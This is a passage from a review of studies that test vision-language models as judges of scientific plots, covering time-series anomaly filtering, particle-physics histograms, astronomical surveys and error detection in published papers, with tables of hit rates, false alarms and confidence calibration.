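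Before filtering, the detector raised 168 alarms on 18 series, and 39 of them pointed to a real anomaly, a precision of 23%. Each series had only one anomaly, but several alarms could point to the same one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | False alarms removed | True alarms kept | Anomalies still detected | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
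| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, with description | 26% | 85% | 94% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, with description | 48% | 85% | 89% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text only, with description | 5.4% | 97% | 94% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, no description | 58% | 67% | 78% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, no description | 5.4% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text only, no description | 0% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

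The 90B vision model without a description removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed four of the 18 real anomalies. The text-only model without a description kept every anomaly only because it confirmed every alarm. The best compromise was the smaller vision model with a description, which removed almost half of the false alarms and dismissed two real anomalies, though two-thirds of the alarms it kept were still false.

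The description made the 11B vision model reject many more alarms and the 90B vision model reject fewer. Anyone who adds background information to a filter's prompt should therefore measure its effect on their own model.

These percentages are uncertain because four of the 18 series produced 115 of the 129 false alarms, so a model that happened to do well on two or three of them would get a good score. Yang and colleagues also tuned the detector using the true position and length of each anomaly, which a real user wouldn't know. The Llama models date from 2024, and newer ones may filter much better.

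A filter like this can't recover an anomaly that the detector missed. VLM4TS lets the model add intervals to recover such anomalies, but the model can also add false ones.

### A histogram test from particle physics

Particle physicists produce many histograms and compare them across software versions to catch unexpected changes. Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on this task in *CelloAI Benchmarks*. They gave the models a histogram with a "reference" curve and a "monitored" curve, and asked them to list the outlying points and the regions where the curves differed.

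| Model, best setting for each task | F1 for outliers | F1 for regions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0 | 0.60 |

InternVL, the best model on outliers, found half of them, and a third of the points it listed were wrong. On the disagreeing regions, Qwen and Gemma both had a hit rate of 66% and a precision of 55%. Gemma found none of the outliers, so a model can do as well as any other on regions and still fail to find single outlying points.

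The scores come from one synthetic histogram and three small open models. Atif and colleagues ran each setting ten times, but repeated runs on the same image only measure how repeatable the answers are. Qwen's outlier score was 0.50 every time, while its average score for regions fell to 0.39 at the highest temperature. The test also had no null plot, so it can't measure false alarms. The design is useful for a benchmark, but the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

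### How experiments monitor their data

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), staff on shift traditionally look for detector malfunctions by comparing histograms with references from earlier good data, with help from automatic checks. The large detectors there have around 100 million readout channels, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026). A missed malfunction can bias or even invalidate an analysis, and flagging too much makes physicists throw away good data.

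Gavrikov, García Pardiñas and Garfagnini (2025) describe a system for automating much of this work in *DINAMO*. Its basic version keeps a reference histogram that is a weighted average of past good runs, with recent runs counting most. For each new run, it computes:

χ² = (1/N) Σ (x − μ)² / (σₓ² + σ_μ²)

The sum covers all N bins. In each bin, x is the new value, μ is the reference value, and the two σ terms are their uncertainties. The result is close to 1 if the run differs from the reference only by the expected noise. The system can automatically accept runs whose result is below a threshold and send the rest to a person, with a plot showing which bins deviate most.

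In simulations, the basic version had a median hit rate of 95.6% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. A version that uses a neural network to predict the reference had rates of 96.6% and 3.1%. After a sudden change in operating conditions, both versions wrongly flagged about two good runs before they adapted. The LHCb experiment was putting the basic version into service when Gavrikov and colleagues wrote their paper.

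Real data are harder. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, planted eight types of defect in real collision data from the ATLAS experiment. The data come in blocks of about a minute, and each block has 20 monitored histograms. Wang compared the methods at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Method | Defective blocks found |
|---|---|
| Test that knows the defect's pattern | 63% |
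| Classifier trained on planted defects | 43% |
| Scan for common defect patterns | 25% |
| Comparison with the average of earlier runs | 7% |
| Autoencoder (a neural network trained to reproduce normal histograms) | 3% |

The choice of reference mattered more than the algorithm. A typical clean block had a χ² of 1.1 when Wang compared it with the rest of its own run, but 5.9 when he compared it with other runs. Normal changes in operating conditions therefore looked like defects. A VLM shown a reference curve from a different run would face the same problem.

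Wang didn't test any VLMs, so there is no direct comparison. But at a 2% base rate, a detector with a 43% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 47%. That is far higher than the 3% calculated for Gemini 3 Pro's results on software incidents, even though Gemini caught twice the share of anomalies.

### When to test the numbers first

A statistical test should come first whenever the numbers are available and their expected values can be specified, especially for single points. The test's threshold gives direct control over the false-alarm rate, which a prompt does not. In a series of 400 independent values with Gaussian noise, flagging everything more than three standard deviations from its expected value would produce about one false flag per clean series on average. Raising the threshold to 4.2 standard deviations would limit false alarms to about 1% of clean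 series.

Tests are also better at finding small shifts spread over many bins. If a bin should contain 100 events, random noise typically moves it by about 10, so a count of 130 stands out in a plot. Ten bins with 110 events each provide about as much evidence of a defect, but none of them looks unusual. A test that adds up the right bins would catch either defect about three quarters of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detection is much harder when those bins aren't known in advance. Wang's classifier found only 19% of defects about this strong or slightly stronger, but 98% of the strongest ones.

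Looking at the plot is more useful for anomalies that no test covers, since purpose-built detectors can miss most of them. When Wang left a type of defect out of the training data, the classifier found only 18% of the defects of that type, fewer than the simple scan did. Adding generic, made-up failures to the training data raised this to 34%. A VLM might notice some of the remaining defects, but that would help only if it rarely flagged clean histograms.

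Some serious problems are easiest to find without any histogram. In one ATLAS run, every event that Wang read carried an error flag from part of the detector, so counting the flagged events would have caught the problem. Methods that compare each block with the rest of its run can't detect a fault that affects the whole run, and a comparison with similar runs ranked this one only tenth most unusual.

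## Separating real objects from artefacts in astronomical surveys

Most of the tests on time series and histograms included few or no clean plots. Astronomical surveys have plenty because their search software produces huge numbers of candidates, most of them spurious, and people have already judged many of these by eye. In this section, a hit is a real object that the model labels as real, and a false alarm is an artefact or chance pattern that it labels as real.

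### Dwarf galaxies in diagnostic plots

The Milky Way has small companion galaxies so faint that they appear only as a slight excess of stars. According to *Discovery and Spectroscopic Characterization of a Distant, Compact Milky Way Satellite* (2026), the DELVE survey's software searches for them by flagging spots with unusually many old, metal-poor stars. The software flagged more than 40,000 spots, too many for the team to inspect, so they recruited volunteers through the website Zooniverse.

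People looking at diagnostic plots can find galaxies that a strict numerical cut would miss. *Ultra-Faint Milky Way Satellites Discovered in Carina, Phoenix, and Telescopium* (2025) reports that team members spotted two new satellites in these plots while preparing the campaign. Neither satellite passes the conservative thresholds of a systematic census.

Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, gave the volunteers' task to GPT-5-mini. For each candidate, the model had to interpret together the same set of diagnostic plots the volunteers saw, with nearly the same written instructions and no example images. It answered "Dwarf" or "Junk" and gave a confidence level and an explanation. In the volunteer campaign, more than 1,650 people classified 43,677 candidates, 2,600 simulated galaxies and 57 known dwarf galaxies, with 25 votes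 per item.

GPT-5-mini labelled 12,599 (29%) of the 43,677 candidates as dwarfs. It recognised 55 of the 57 known dwarfs, and the two it missed are hard for people to recognise too.

Very few of those 12,599 can be real. One of the survey's two search programs has found at least 32 ultra-faint satellites in data from the same camera, so there are not thousands more to find. If the candidates included 100 undiscovered galaxies and the model flagged all of them, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, and its false-alarm rate would be about 29%. The model could still be useful as a first filter because it would remove 71% of the candidates, but someone would have to look at the other 12,599.

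The model's hit rate would probably be lower on new dwarfs than on the known ones. Astronomers have already found these 57, so they are likely to be easier to see than the galaxies still missing. The 2,600 simulated galaxies would make a better test, especially if sorted by faintness, but Tanoglidis and colleagues don't report the model's results on them.

### What agreement with volunteers measures

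Tanoglidis and colleagues also compared the model with the volunteers on clear cases, which were candidates that either more than 85% or fewer than 15% of volunteers had called dwarfs. On these, the model had a precision of 95% and a hit rate of 89%.

This subset makes the model look better than it is because it leaves out every candidate that divided the volunteers. The model agreed least with the majority on those candidates, and their plots are the ones for which a scientist would most want a second opinion.

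The 95% also measures agreement with the volunteers, not correctness. A candidate counts as a dwarf here if the volunteers thought it looked like one, and nobody has confirmed most of these candidates with further observations. The model and the volunteers followed nearly the same instructions, so a misleading rule could lead both to the same mistake.

Tanoglidis and colleagues found better agreement between the model and the volunteers when they looked at averages. They grouped the candidates by their share of positive votes, and in each group the model labelled about that same share as dwarfs. So roughly 29% of the volunteers' votes must have been positive overall, about the same as the share of candidates the model labelled as dwarfs.

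But a single typical volunteer would produce the same pattern. Among candidates with 60% positive votes, the volunteer would say "dwarf", and so agree with the majority, about 60% of the time. A model that reliably predicted the majority verdict would call all of these candidates dwarfs. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to behave more like one extra volunteer than like the panel of 25.

### Radio bursts and the strength of planted signals

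*Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (Santos, Queiroz and colleagues, 2026) had more reliable labels and a large set of null plots. A fast radio burst lasts a few milliseconds. Its lower frequencies reach the telescope later than its higher ones, so it forms a curved sweep in a plot of signal strength against time and frequency. The model has to distinguish this sweep from noise and from interference by phones, satellites and other human sources.

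Santos and colleagues used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, without training it for the task. They tested it first on simulated plots and then on real ones from the FAST radio telescope in China.

| Plots | Bursts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 905 of 1,000 | 24 of 500 with interference, 0 of 500 with noise only |
| Real | 171 of 600 | 2 of 1,000 |

The model's false-alarm rate on real data was 0.2%, far lower than the rates of the models that over-flagged time series. One likely reason is that the prompt described the shape of a burst and listed the kinds of noise and interference to reject. If 2% of plots contained a burst, about 74% of the model's flags would be correct.

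The hit rate fell from 90.5% on simulated bursts to 28.5% on real ones. The simulated bursts were much too easy. Santos and colleagues found that they stood out from the noise in the image by a median of 277 standard deviations, compared with 9.4 for the real bursts. The model found 84% of the real bursts above 15 standard deviations but only one of the 77 below 5. A test of a plot judge can also overstate its hit rate if the planted anomalies are too conspicuous.

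The plotting also discarded information, because it averaged the data down to fit the image given to Gemma. SwinYNet, a detector built for this task, read the original files at full resolution and found 574 of the same 600 bursts with no false alarms.

### Artefacts in telescope images

Two other studies use cutouts instead of plots. A cutout is a small piece of a telescope image centred on a suspected object. It has no axes or legend, so these studies don't test whether a model can read values. But the model compares a new image with a reference image and an image of the difference between them, much as it would compare data with a reference curve and a panel of residuals. The lessons about examples, labels and confidence should carry over to plots better than the exact percentages.

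In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to separate real changes in the sky, such as exploding stars, from artefacts. The artefacts included cosmic-ray streaks, spikes of light around bright stars and badly aligned images. The image cutouts came from three surveys, with 2,000 to 3,200 candidates each. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

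| Survey | Accuracy | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 91.9% | 88.5% | 94.5% | about 10% |
| MeerLICHT | 93.4% | 87.7% | 98.7% | about 11% |
| Pan-STARRS | 94.1% | 95.4% | 93.1% | about 5% |

About half of the candidates in each collection were real. If only 2% were real, the precision on MeerLICHT would fall to about 16%. The Vera Rubin Observatory should produce around 10 million alerts a night, so even a false-alarm rate of a few percent would mean hundreds of thousands of false alarms. Neural networks trained to separate real objects from artefacts are commonly more than 98% accurate and take milliseconds per image, while a large language model takes several seconds.

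The false-alarm rates for ATLAS and Pan-STARRS may also be too low. Astronomers labelled the real objects in those collections by hand, but the artefacts came from lists of candidates that the surveys' software had rejected. This leaves out artefacts that fool the software, which could be harder for Gemini too. For MeerLICHT, experts labelled both the real objects and the artefacts.

Gemini's main advantage was that it needed little labelled data. For each survey, Stoppa and colleagues put 15 examples in the prompt, each with three images, the correct label and an astronomer's explanation. The MeerLICHT set had nine artefacts and six real objects, chosen to cover the common types. Compared with using 15 examples, accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower with 12, 1.4 points lower with six and 6.9 points lower with three.

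Most of the measured gain therefore came from increasing the number of examples from three to six. A scientist could easily collect that many plots of each common defect, along with some without defects. But Stoppa and colleagues report only accuracy for the smaller sets, so it isn't clear whether more examples mainly raised the hit rate or reduced false alarms.

The choice of examples had little effect on accuracy. When Stoppa and colleagues tried five new sets of 15 examples about six months later, accuracy typically varied by about 0.2 percentage points between sets. They kept the wording of their prompt fixed, but Drozdova and colleagues changed theirs when testing on radio galaxies and saw much larger variation.

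Google had updated the model in the meantime without changing its name. Accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to 96.2%, and precision from 87.7% to 92.9%. A judge that runs on a commercial service could also get worse without notice.

### When "always real" is a strong competitor

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky. There were 300 alerts in each of five classes: supernovae, variable stars, active galactic nuclei (bright galaxy centres powered by black holes), asteroids and artefacts. For each alert, the models saw the three cutouts and 19 measurements, such as brightness and the number of earlier detections. They first had to decide whether the alert was real.

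The 13 model configurations scored between 77% and 87% on that first decision. Only 300 of the 1,500 alerts are artefacts, so a program that always answered "real" would score 80%. This stage is therefore not solved, although Chen and colleagues describe it as "essentially solved".

The accuracy on artefacts alone gives a very different picture. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

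| Model | Accuracy, real or artefact | Artefacts rejected | Real objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 87% | 63% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 85% | 60% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 84% | 38% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 83% | 25% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high reasoning | 82% | 52% | 90% |
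| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 81% | 11% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 77% | 24% | 91% |

Even the best model accepted more than a third of the artefacts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but caught half as many artefacts, so someone choosing between them by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one for filtering out artefacts.

Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning, a small model, had the highest score, 87.1%. It gave usable answers for only 317 alerts, because its reasoning often exceeded the length limit. It caught one of the 39 artefacts among those alerts. Always answering "real" would have scored 87.7% on the same alerts.

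Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released successors to the models in the table, which may reject more artefacts.

The labels add more uncertainty because they come from ALeRCE, a machine-learning system that classifies alerts, and not from people. Chen and colleagues chose alerts that ALeRCE had classified with high confidence, with a probability above 95% for each artefact. A model that gave a correct answer that differed from ALeRCE's label would still be marked wrong.

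Five astronomers classified 15 of the alerts into the five classes and could also answer "don't know". They matched ALeRCE's label in 31% of their attempts, counting "don't know" as wrong, and the best astronomer scored 47%. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning scored 53% on the same alerts and 61% on the whole benchmark.

This comparison of 15 alerts is poor evidence that the model is better than an expert, because the difference between 53% and 47% is a single alert. The low human scores may mean that the cutouts and measurements often don't contain enough information, or that some labels are wrong. A majority of the experts agreed with ALeRCE on only four of the 15 alerts. The human baseline also covers all five classes, so it doesn't show how well people reject artefacts.

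### Confidence ratings that carry little information

A judge that raises many false alarms would still be useful if its confidence showed which flags to trust, because scientists could then check the most promising ones first. The surveys provide several tests of this, and most of the results are disappointing.

GPT-5-mini gave "High" confidence to only 135 (about 1%) of the 12,599 candidates it classified as dwarfs. Its confidence rose with the share of volunteers who agreed, but a scientist who followed up only the "High" ratings would ignore the other 99% and have no good way to rank them.

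The prompt asked Gemma 4 E2B for the probability of a radio burst, from 0 to 1, and explained what each range meant. On the 2,000 simulated plots, the model used only 0.15, 0.25 and 0.85. It gave 0.85 to every plot it flagged, so for those plots the probability added no information to the verdict.

In AstroAlertBench, the models rated their own reasoning from 0 to 5. For 11 of the 13 configurations, the average rating was at least 4 on more than 90% of alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated itself 4.89 on average but classified 42% of alerts correctly. The two Claude Opus 4.7 configurations gave themselves the lowest ratings, about 3.99, although the one with reasoning was the most accurate. Self-ratings are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

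It matters more to a user whether a model's ratings separate its own right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning did best on this measure. It was right on 53% of the alerts it rated 4 or higher and on 39% of the others. Turning on reasoning raised its accuracy to about 60% in both groups, which removed the difference.

Even in the best case, Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning, the ratings are not much help in finding errors. An astronomer who rechecked every alert the model had rated below 4 would recheck a third of all alerts and find 39% of the model's errors. Rechecking a random third would find 33%.

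The prompt may partly explain this, because it instructed the models to rate the quality of their written reasoning as well as their confidence in the answer. But the ratings could also be poor measures of reasoning quality. One alert was for an asteroid, so the new image showed a bright point where the reference image showed nothing. Qwen3.5-35B, run without reasoning, wrote that the source was in both images and called it a variable star. It rated this interpretation 5 out of 5, while the experts rated its written reasoning 2.8 on average.

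Stoppa and colleagues had better results when they asked Gemini to grade its explanations in a separate step. Explanations of wrong classifications tended to get lower grades, both from Gemini and from twelve astronomers who graded 200 of them. They then added some of the low-graded cases to the examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4% to 96.7%. The gain may be smaller on new images, because they measured it on the same collection that supplied the added examples. Google's update alone later brought accuracy to 96.2%.

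### Repeated runs and second looks

Another way to measure confidence is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Tanoglidis and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 randomly chosen candidates. On average, it answered "Dwarf" more often for candidates with a larger share of positive votes from volunteers. But when the team grouped the candidates by how often the model answered "Dwarf", every group contained some that volunteers had mostly accepted and some that they had mostly rejected.

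A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose 900 candidates each got 10% positive votes and 100 candidates each got 90%. The model accepts 90 candidates from each group in all ten runs and always rejects the rest. Its average acceptance rates for the two groups, 10% and 90%, match the volunteers' rates exactly. Yet 90 of the 180 candidates it always accepts got only 10% positive votes from volunteers.

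As in the earlier tests of reading values, repeated runs can give the same wrong answer. In the later MeerLICHT test, accuracy varied by only about 0.03 percentage points between repeated runs with the same examples, or roughly one candidate in 3,200. About 4% of the answers were wrong in each run, and most of the errors were probably the same from run to run.

In a different test, Chen and colleagues showed each model its first answers and asked it to reconsider, without saying whether they were right. They used 35 alerts per model, all with self-ratings below 4. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning corrected 15 of its 22 wrong answers and kept all 13 right ones. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning corrected six wrong answers but changed three right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its classifications, though its average self-rating rose by 0.43. Reconsidering can therefore help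 a lot, but the benefit depends on the model, and a higher self-rating afterwards does not show that the answer improved.

Using several different judges is more promising than running the same one repeatedly. Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification*, combined 15 judges, made from four small models with up to four prompts each. Some prompts set a low threshold for calling a galaxy a merger, and others required strong evidence. The test used images of 41 simulated galaxies, so the correct classifications were known.

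Chiaberge and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's measured error rates. If a judge has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, its vote for "merger" multiplies the odds of a merger by h/f, and its vote against multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). A "merger" vote from a judge that catches 90% of mergers but also votes "merger" for 60% of other galaxies multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The same vote from a stricter judge, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, multiplies them by 6.

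The combined judges were confident about 30 of the 41 galaxies and right about 25 of those. A panel of 14 people had made six errors on the same galaxies, compared with the models' five, but had left fewer undecided. Weighting the votes gave an accuracy 17 percentage points higher than a simple majority vote.

These results are probably too good, because Chiaberge and colleagues measured the error rates on the same galaxies they used for the test. The formula also assumes that the judges make independent errors, but the judges are four prompts for one model and are likely to share many errors. A fair test would calculate the weights from one set of images and measure the accuracy on another.

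## Finding errors and misleading design in published figures

Using a model to review a paper is harder than using one in an astronomical survey, where it is clear what to look for and the model judges one candidate at a time. The paper may have a dozen figures, most of them sound, and an error may be visible only when the reader compares a curve or an arrow with a sentence several pages away.

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models catch such errors without help. It used 31 complete manuscripts in which human reviewers had documented a conflict involving a figure. In one manuscript, the caption assigns text input to one of three setups, but the diagram shows a photograph going into that setup. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the pages as images, with a request for a critical review and an instruction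 not to assume that the paper contained an error.

| What the review did | Share of 1,445 reviews |
|---|---|
| Didn't mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern that the graders didn't accept as the documented conflict | 23.2% |
| Diagnosed the documented conflict, according to the graders | 3.3% |

60.6% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 47 reviews got credit for finding what was wrong with it. In about half of the reviews, the pages had a border around either the flawed figure or an unrelated one, but the border made almost no difference.

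Even 3.3% is probably too high. The graders were two AI models, and two of the paper's authors audited a sample without seeing the grades. Both authors confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted diagnoses on which they could reach a decision, and they jointly confirmed none of the rejected ones. If the same share of all 47 accepted diagnoses were correct, the true rate would be about 1.7%, though 19 is a small sample. One manuscript supplied 10 of the 47, and the documented conflict between its table and its figure is debatable. The table shows how often a search selected each set of inputs, while the figure shows how well systems performed after training, so the two rankings can differ without contradicting each other.

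Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews. These made up 15% of its reviews, compared with 0.8% for the other five models combined. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure in 76% of its reviews but received credit for a diagnosis in fewer than 1%. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in this test.

The reviews mentioned the flawed figure or table 58% of the time and the nearest one without a flaw 54% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A paragraph about a figure is therefore weak evidence that the model checked it.

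### Telling the model which figure to check

In a separate run with 186 reviews per condition, Zhang and colleagues tested whether directing the models to the flawed figure helped. With the neutral prompt, the graders accepted 4.3% of the reviews as diagnosing the conflict. This rose to 20.4% when the prompt also named the figure and its page, without hinting that it was flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 16% to 45% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 10% to 35%, though each of these percentages comes from only 31 reviews. Nobody audited this run by hand, so these rates are probably too high as well.

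The gain persisted for errors that exist only in the drawing, such as a misplaced arrow or a wrong bar height. On the 20 manuscripts with such errors, accepted diagnoses rose from 1.7% to 15.8%. Models that received only the text diagnosed none of these errors in 120 reviews.

A real reviewer doesn't know which figure is flawed, so Zhang and colleagues also had the models choose which ones to check. Each model listed the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims, then checked its top three. The rate of accepted diagnoses was 4.8%, about the same as with no help. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs, because a figure can be important without being suspicious.

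Even when their top three included the flawed figure, the models diagnosed the conflict in only four of 64 runs. On the same manuscripts, the same models diagnosed it 10 times when the prompt named only that figure, and 13 times when they were also asked whether it was consistent with the rest of the paper. These numbers are small, but they suggest checking one figure per request.

When Zhang and colleagues asked models about the flawed figure by name, the share of reviews that raised a concern about it rose from 20% to 82%. This is a loose count, which includes any sentence that names the figure and contains a question or a word such as "unclear". Software could easily name every figure in turn, but Zhang and colleagues never named a sound one, so nobody knows how the models would have treated it. If models also criticise 82% of sound figures when asked about them, users can't rely on the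 criticism to identify the flawed ones.

### When the question gives the error away

Models look much better at finding errors when they are told that one exists. The 31 manuscripts came from *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had pointed out in 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The model sees some or all of a paper and answers a four-option multiple-choice question about what the inconsistency is, how to fix it, or which other figure or table conflicts with the one shown.

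The 21 models' average scores ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%, with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scoring highest. Guessing would give 25%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 3.3% for unaided reviews, because the models and tasks differ. But the multiple-choice format makes the task much easier, because the model doesn't have to detect that something is wrong and one of the options already describes the problem correctly.

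Scores also fell as the models had more of the paper to search. GPT-5 identified 64% of the inconsistencies when it saw only the relevant parts, 58% when it saw the whole page and 47% when it saw the whole paper. Selch and colleagues fit the whole paper into five images, so small text may explain some of the drop from 58% to 47%.

The answer options were a bigger problem. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper, apparently by using the options' length and phrasing. Selch and colleagues then rewrote the options in a uniform structured format, which cut that rate to 34%.

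They also tested eight researchers on a subset of the questions. The table compares their accuracy with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Who answered, and how the options were written | Nothing from the paper | Relevant parts | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary sentences | 27.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary sentences | 70.1% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, structured format | 37.3% | 65.8% | 37.8% |

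With ordinary sentences, Gemini seems to beat the researchers. But it scored 70% without the paper, so it had much less left to gain from reading it. Selch and colleagues measure this gain as a share of the room for improvement:

R = (accuracy with the paper − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

With the relevant parts on screen, R is 69% for the researchers and about 38% for Gemini. In the structured format with the whole paper, Gemini's R is about 1%, so having the paper barely helped it. The subset was small, with 40 human answers for each score with the paper and 80 for the score without it, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the small sample alone. Repeating the questions without the image is therefore especially important for multiple-choice tests.

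PRISMM-Bench can't measure false alarms either, because every question has an inconsistency behind it and "nothing is wrong" is never an option.

MuSciClaims, another 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a figure, shown with its caption, supports a scientific claim. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, models were poor at locating the evidence in the figure and tended to judge claims as supported. A model may therefore be too lenient when asked to check a claim, even if it reports too many faults when asked to find them.

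### What an instruction to look for errors buys

The easiest way to get a model to catch more errors is to ask it to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 and checked that each one was detectable. Some edits changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a trend or rewrote the description of a figure. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers with either an ordinary prompt or one that also told them to cross-check numbers, figures and claims.

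| Model and input | Errors found, ordinary prompt | Errors found, told to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Overall, the instruction raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. That is a large gain for one sentence, but the models still missed 78% of the errors.

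Supplying the figures made detection worse overall and raised the scores the models gave the papers. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, with or without figures. Nine of the planted errors were visible only in a figure, and neither model reliably checked any of them against the image. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received, an extreme case of the fabrication that false premises can cause.

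Pixtral-Large did best on invalid statistical claims, where it found about 70% of the errors. A typical example is the claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another with p = 0.08. A reader can catch this error from one sentence, without checking it against a figure.

Alharbi's design can't show whether the verification prompt also produced more false reports, because the models reviewed papers without planted errors only with the ordinary prompt.

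Zhang and colleagues had two other AI models read each review, without access to the documented error, and decide whether the review claimed that two parts of the manuscript contradict each other. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two. At least that share of reviews claimed only a conflict other than the documented error.

| What the model received | Documented conflict diagnosed | Any conflict asserted | Only some other conflict asserted |
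|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 4.3% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Flawed figure named | 20.4% | 44.1% | 24% |
| Flawed figure named, with a question about consistency | 17.2% | 53.8% | 37% |
| Neutral prompt, text only | 2.2% | 36.0% | 34% |

Naming the figure helped more than it hurt, since correct diagnoses rose by 16 percentage points and other conflicts by about 5. Asking about consistency as well made the results worse, because other conflicts rose by another 13 points with no gain in correct diagnoses. Correct diagnoses fell slightly, from 20.4% to 17.2%, which could be chance.

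When no figure was named, a general instruction to check for contradictions raised the diagnosis rate from 4.3% to 7.0%. The uncertainty range includes both no effect and a doubling of the rate, so this doesn't contradict Alharbi's result.

Some of the other conflicts may be real, since the human auditors didn't audit these conditions. But they found very few additional genuine contradictions between figures and text in the unaided reviews. Models also asserted more conflicts when they had only the text and couldn't see the figures, which suggests that they invent some of them.

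A rough calculation suggests that using a model to check every figure could produce far more false reports than real ones. Selch and colleagues found that reviewers had pointed out at least one inconsistency in 17% of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Suppose 100 papers have ten figures each, and 17 of the 1,000 figures are flawed. A model that catches 20.4% of the flawed figures and reports a false conflict in 24% of the sound ones would report three or four real conflicts and about 236 false ones. The 24% comes from reviews of flawed figures and may be too high for sound ones, but even at 5%, the false conflicts would outnumber the real ones by about 14 to 1.

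### Fifteen wrong flags for every right one

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) counted false flags. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Ten models received each paper's text and figures, with a prompt to report only flaws that undermine the paper's scientific validity.

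OpenAI's o3 did best, with a hit rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It raised about 15 unmatched flags for every correct one, or three to four unmatched flags per paper. No other model had a precision above 3.2% or a hit rate above 10.1%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

The precision is a lower limit, because any flag that didn't match a recorded error counted as false, and published papers can easily contain unacknowledged mistakes. But when Son and colleagues had experts examine the flags on several papers, the experts found only one genuine error missing from the records, a surface area in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres per gram.

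Many of the false flags came from misunderstanding the paper. In one case, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. It had read both numbers correctly, but the first is the acid's concentration in the final mixture and the second is its concentration before mixing. The false alarm about the triangular residual plot was also based on an accurate reading.

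Running a model several times finds more errors. A single run of o3 found about 18% of them, and four runs together found about 38%. But combining four runs also accumulates false flags, which could total 12 to 16 per paper if they differ from run to run.

The overall score is also a poor guide to which model should inspect figures. SPOT includes 27 cases of duplicated or manipulated images. In four runs, GPT-4.1 found over 40% of them and o3 found none. Most of o3's overall lead came from finding errors in equations and proofs.

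Alharbi's finding that figures can hinder a model also holds here, at least for weaker models. Son and colleagues removed all the images and tested models on 48 errors that a reader can find from the text alone. GPT-4.1's hit rate rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from zero to 4.7%. But o3 fell from 34.6% to 25.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.7% to 6.9%. The figures apparently helped the two best models understand the paper but mostly distracted the others, so it is worth testing each model with and without images.

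### Altered figures without the paper

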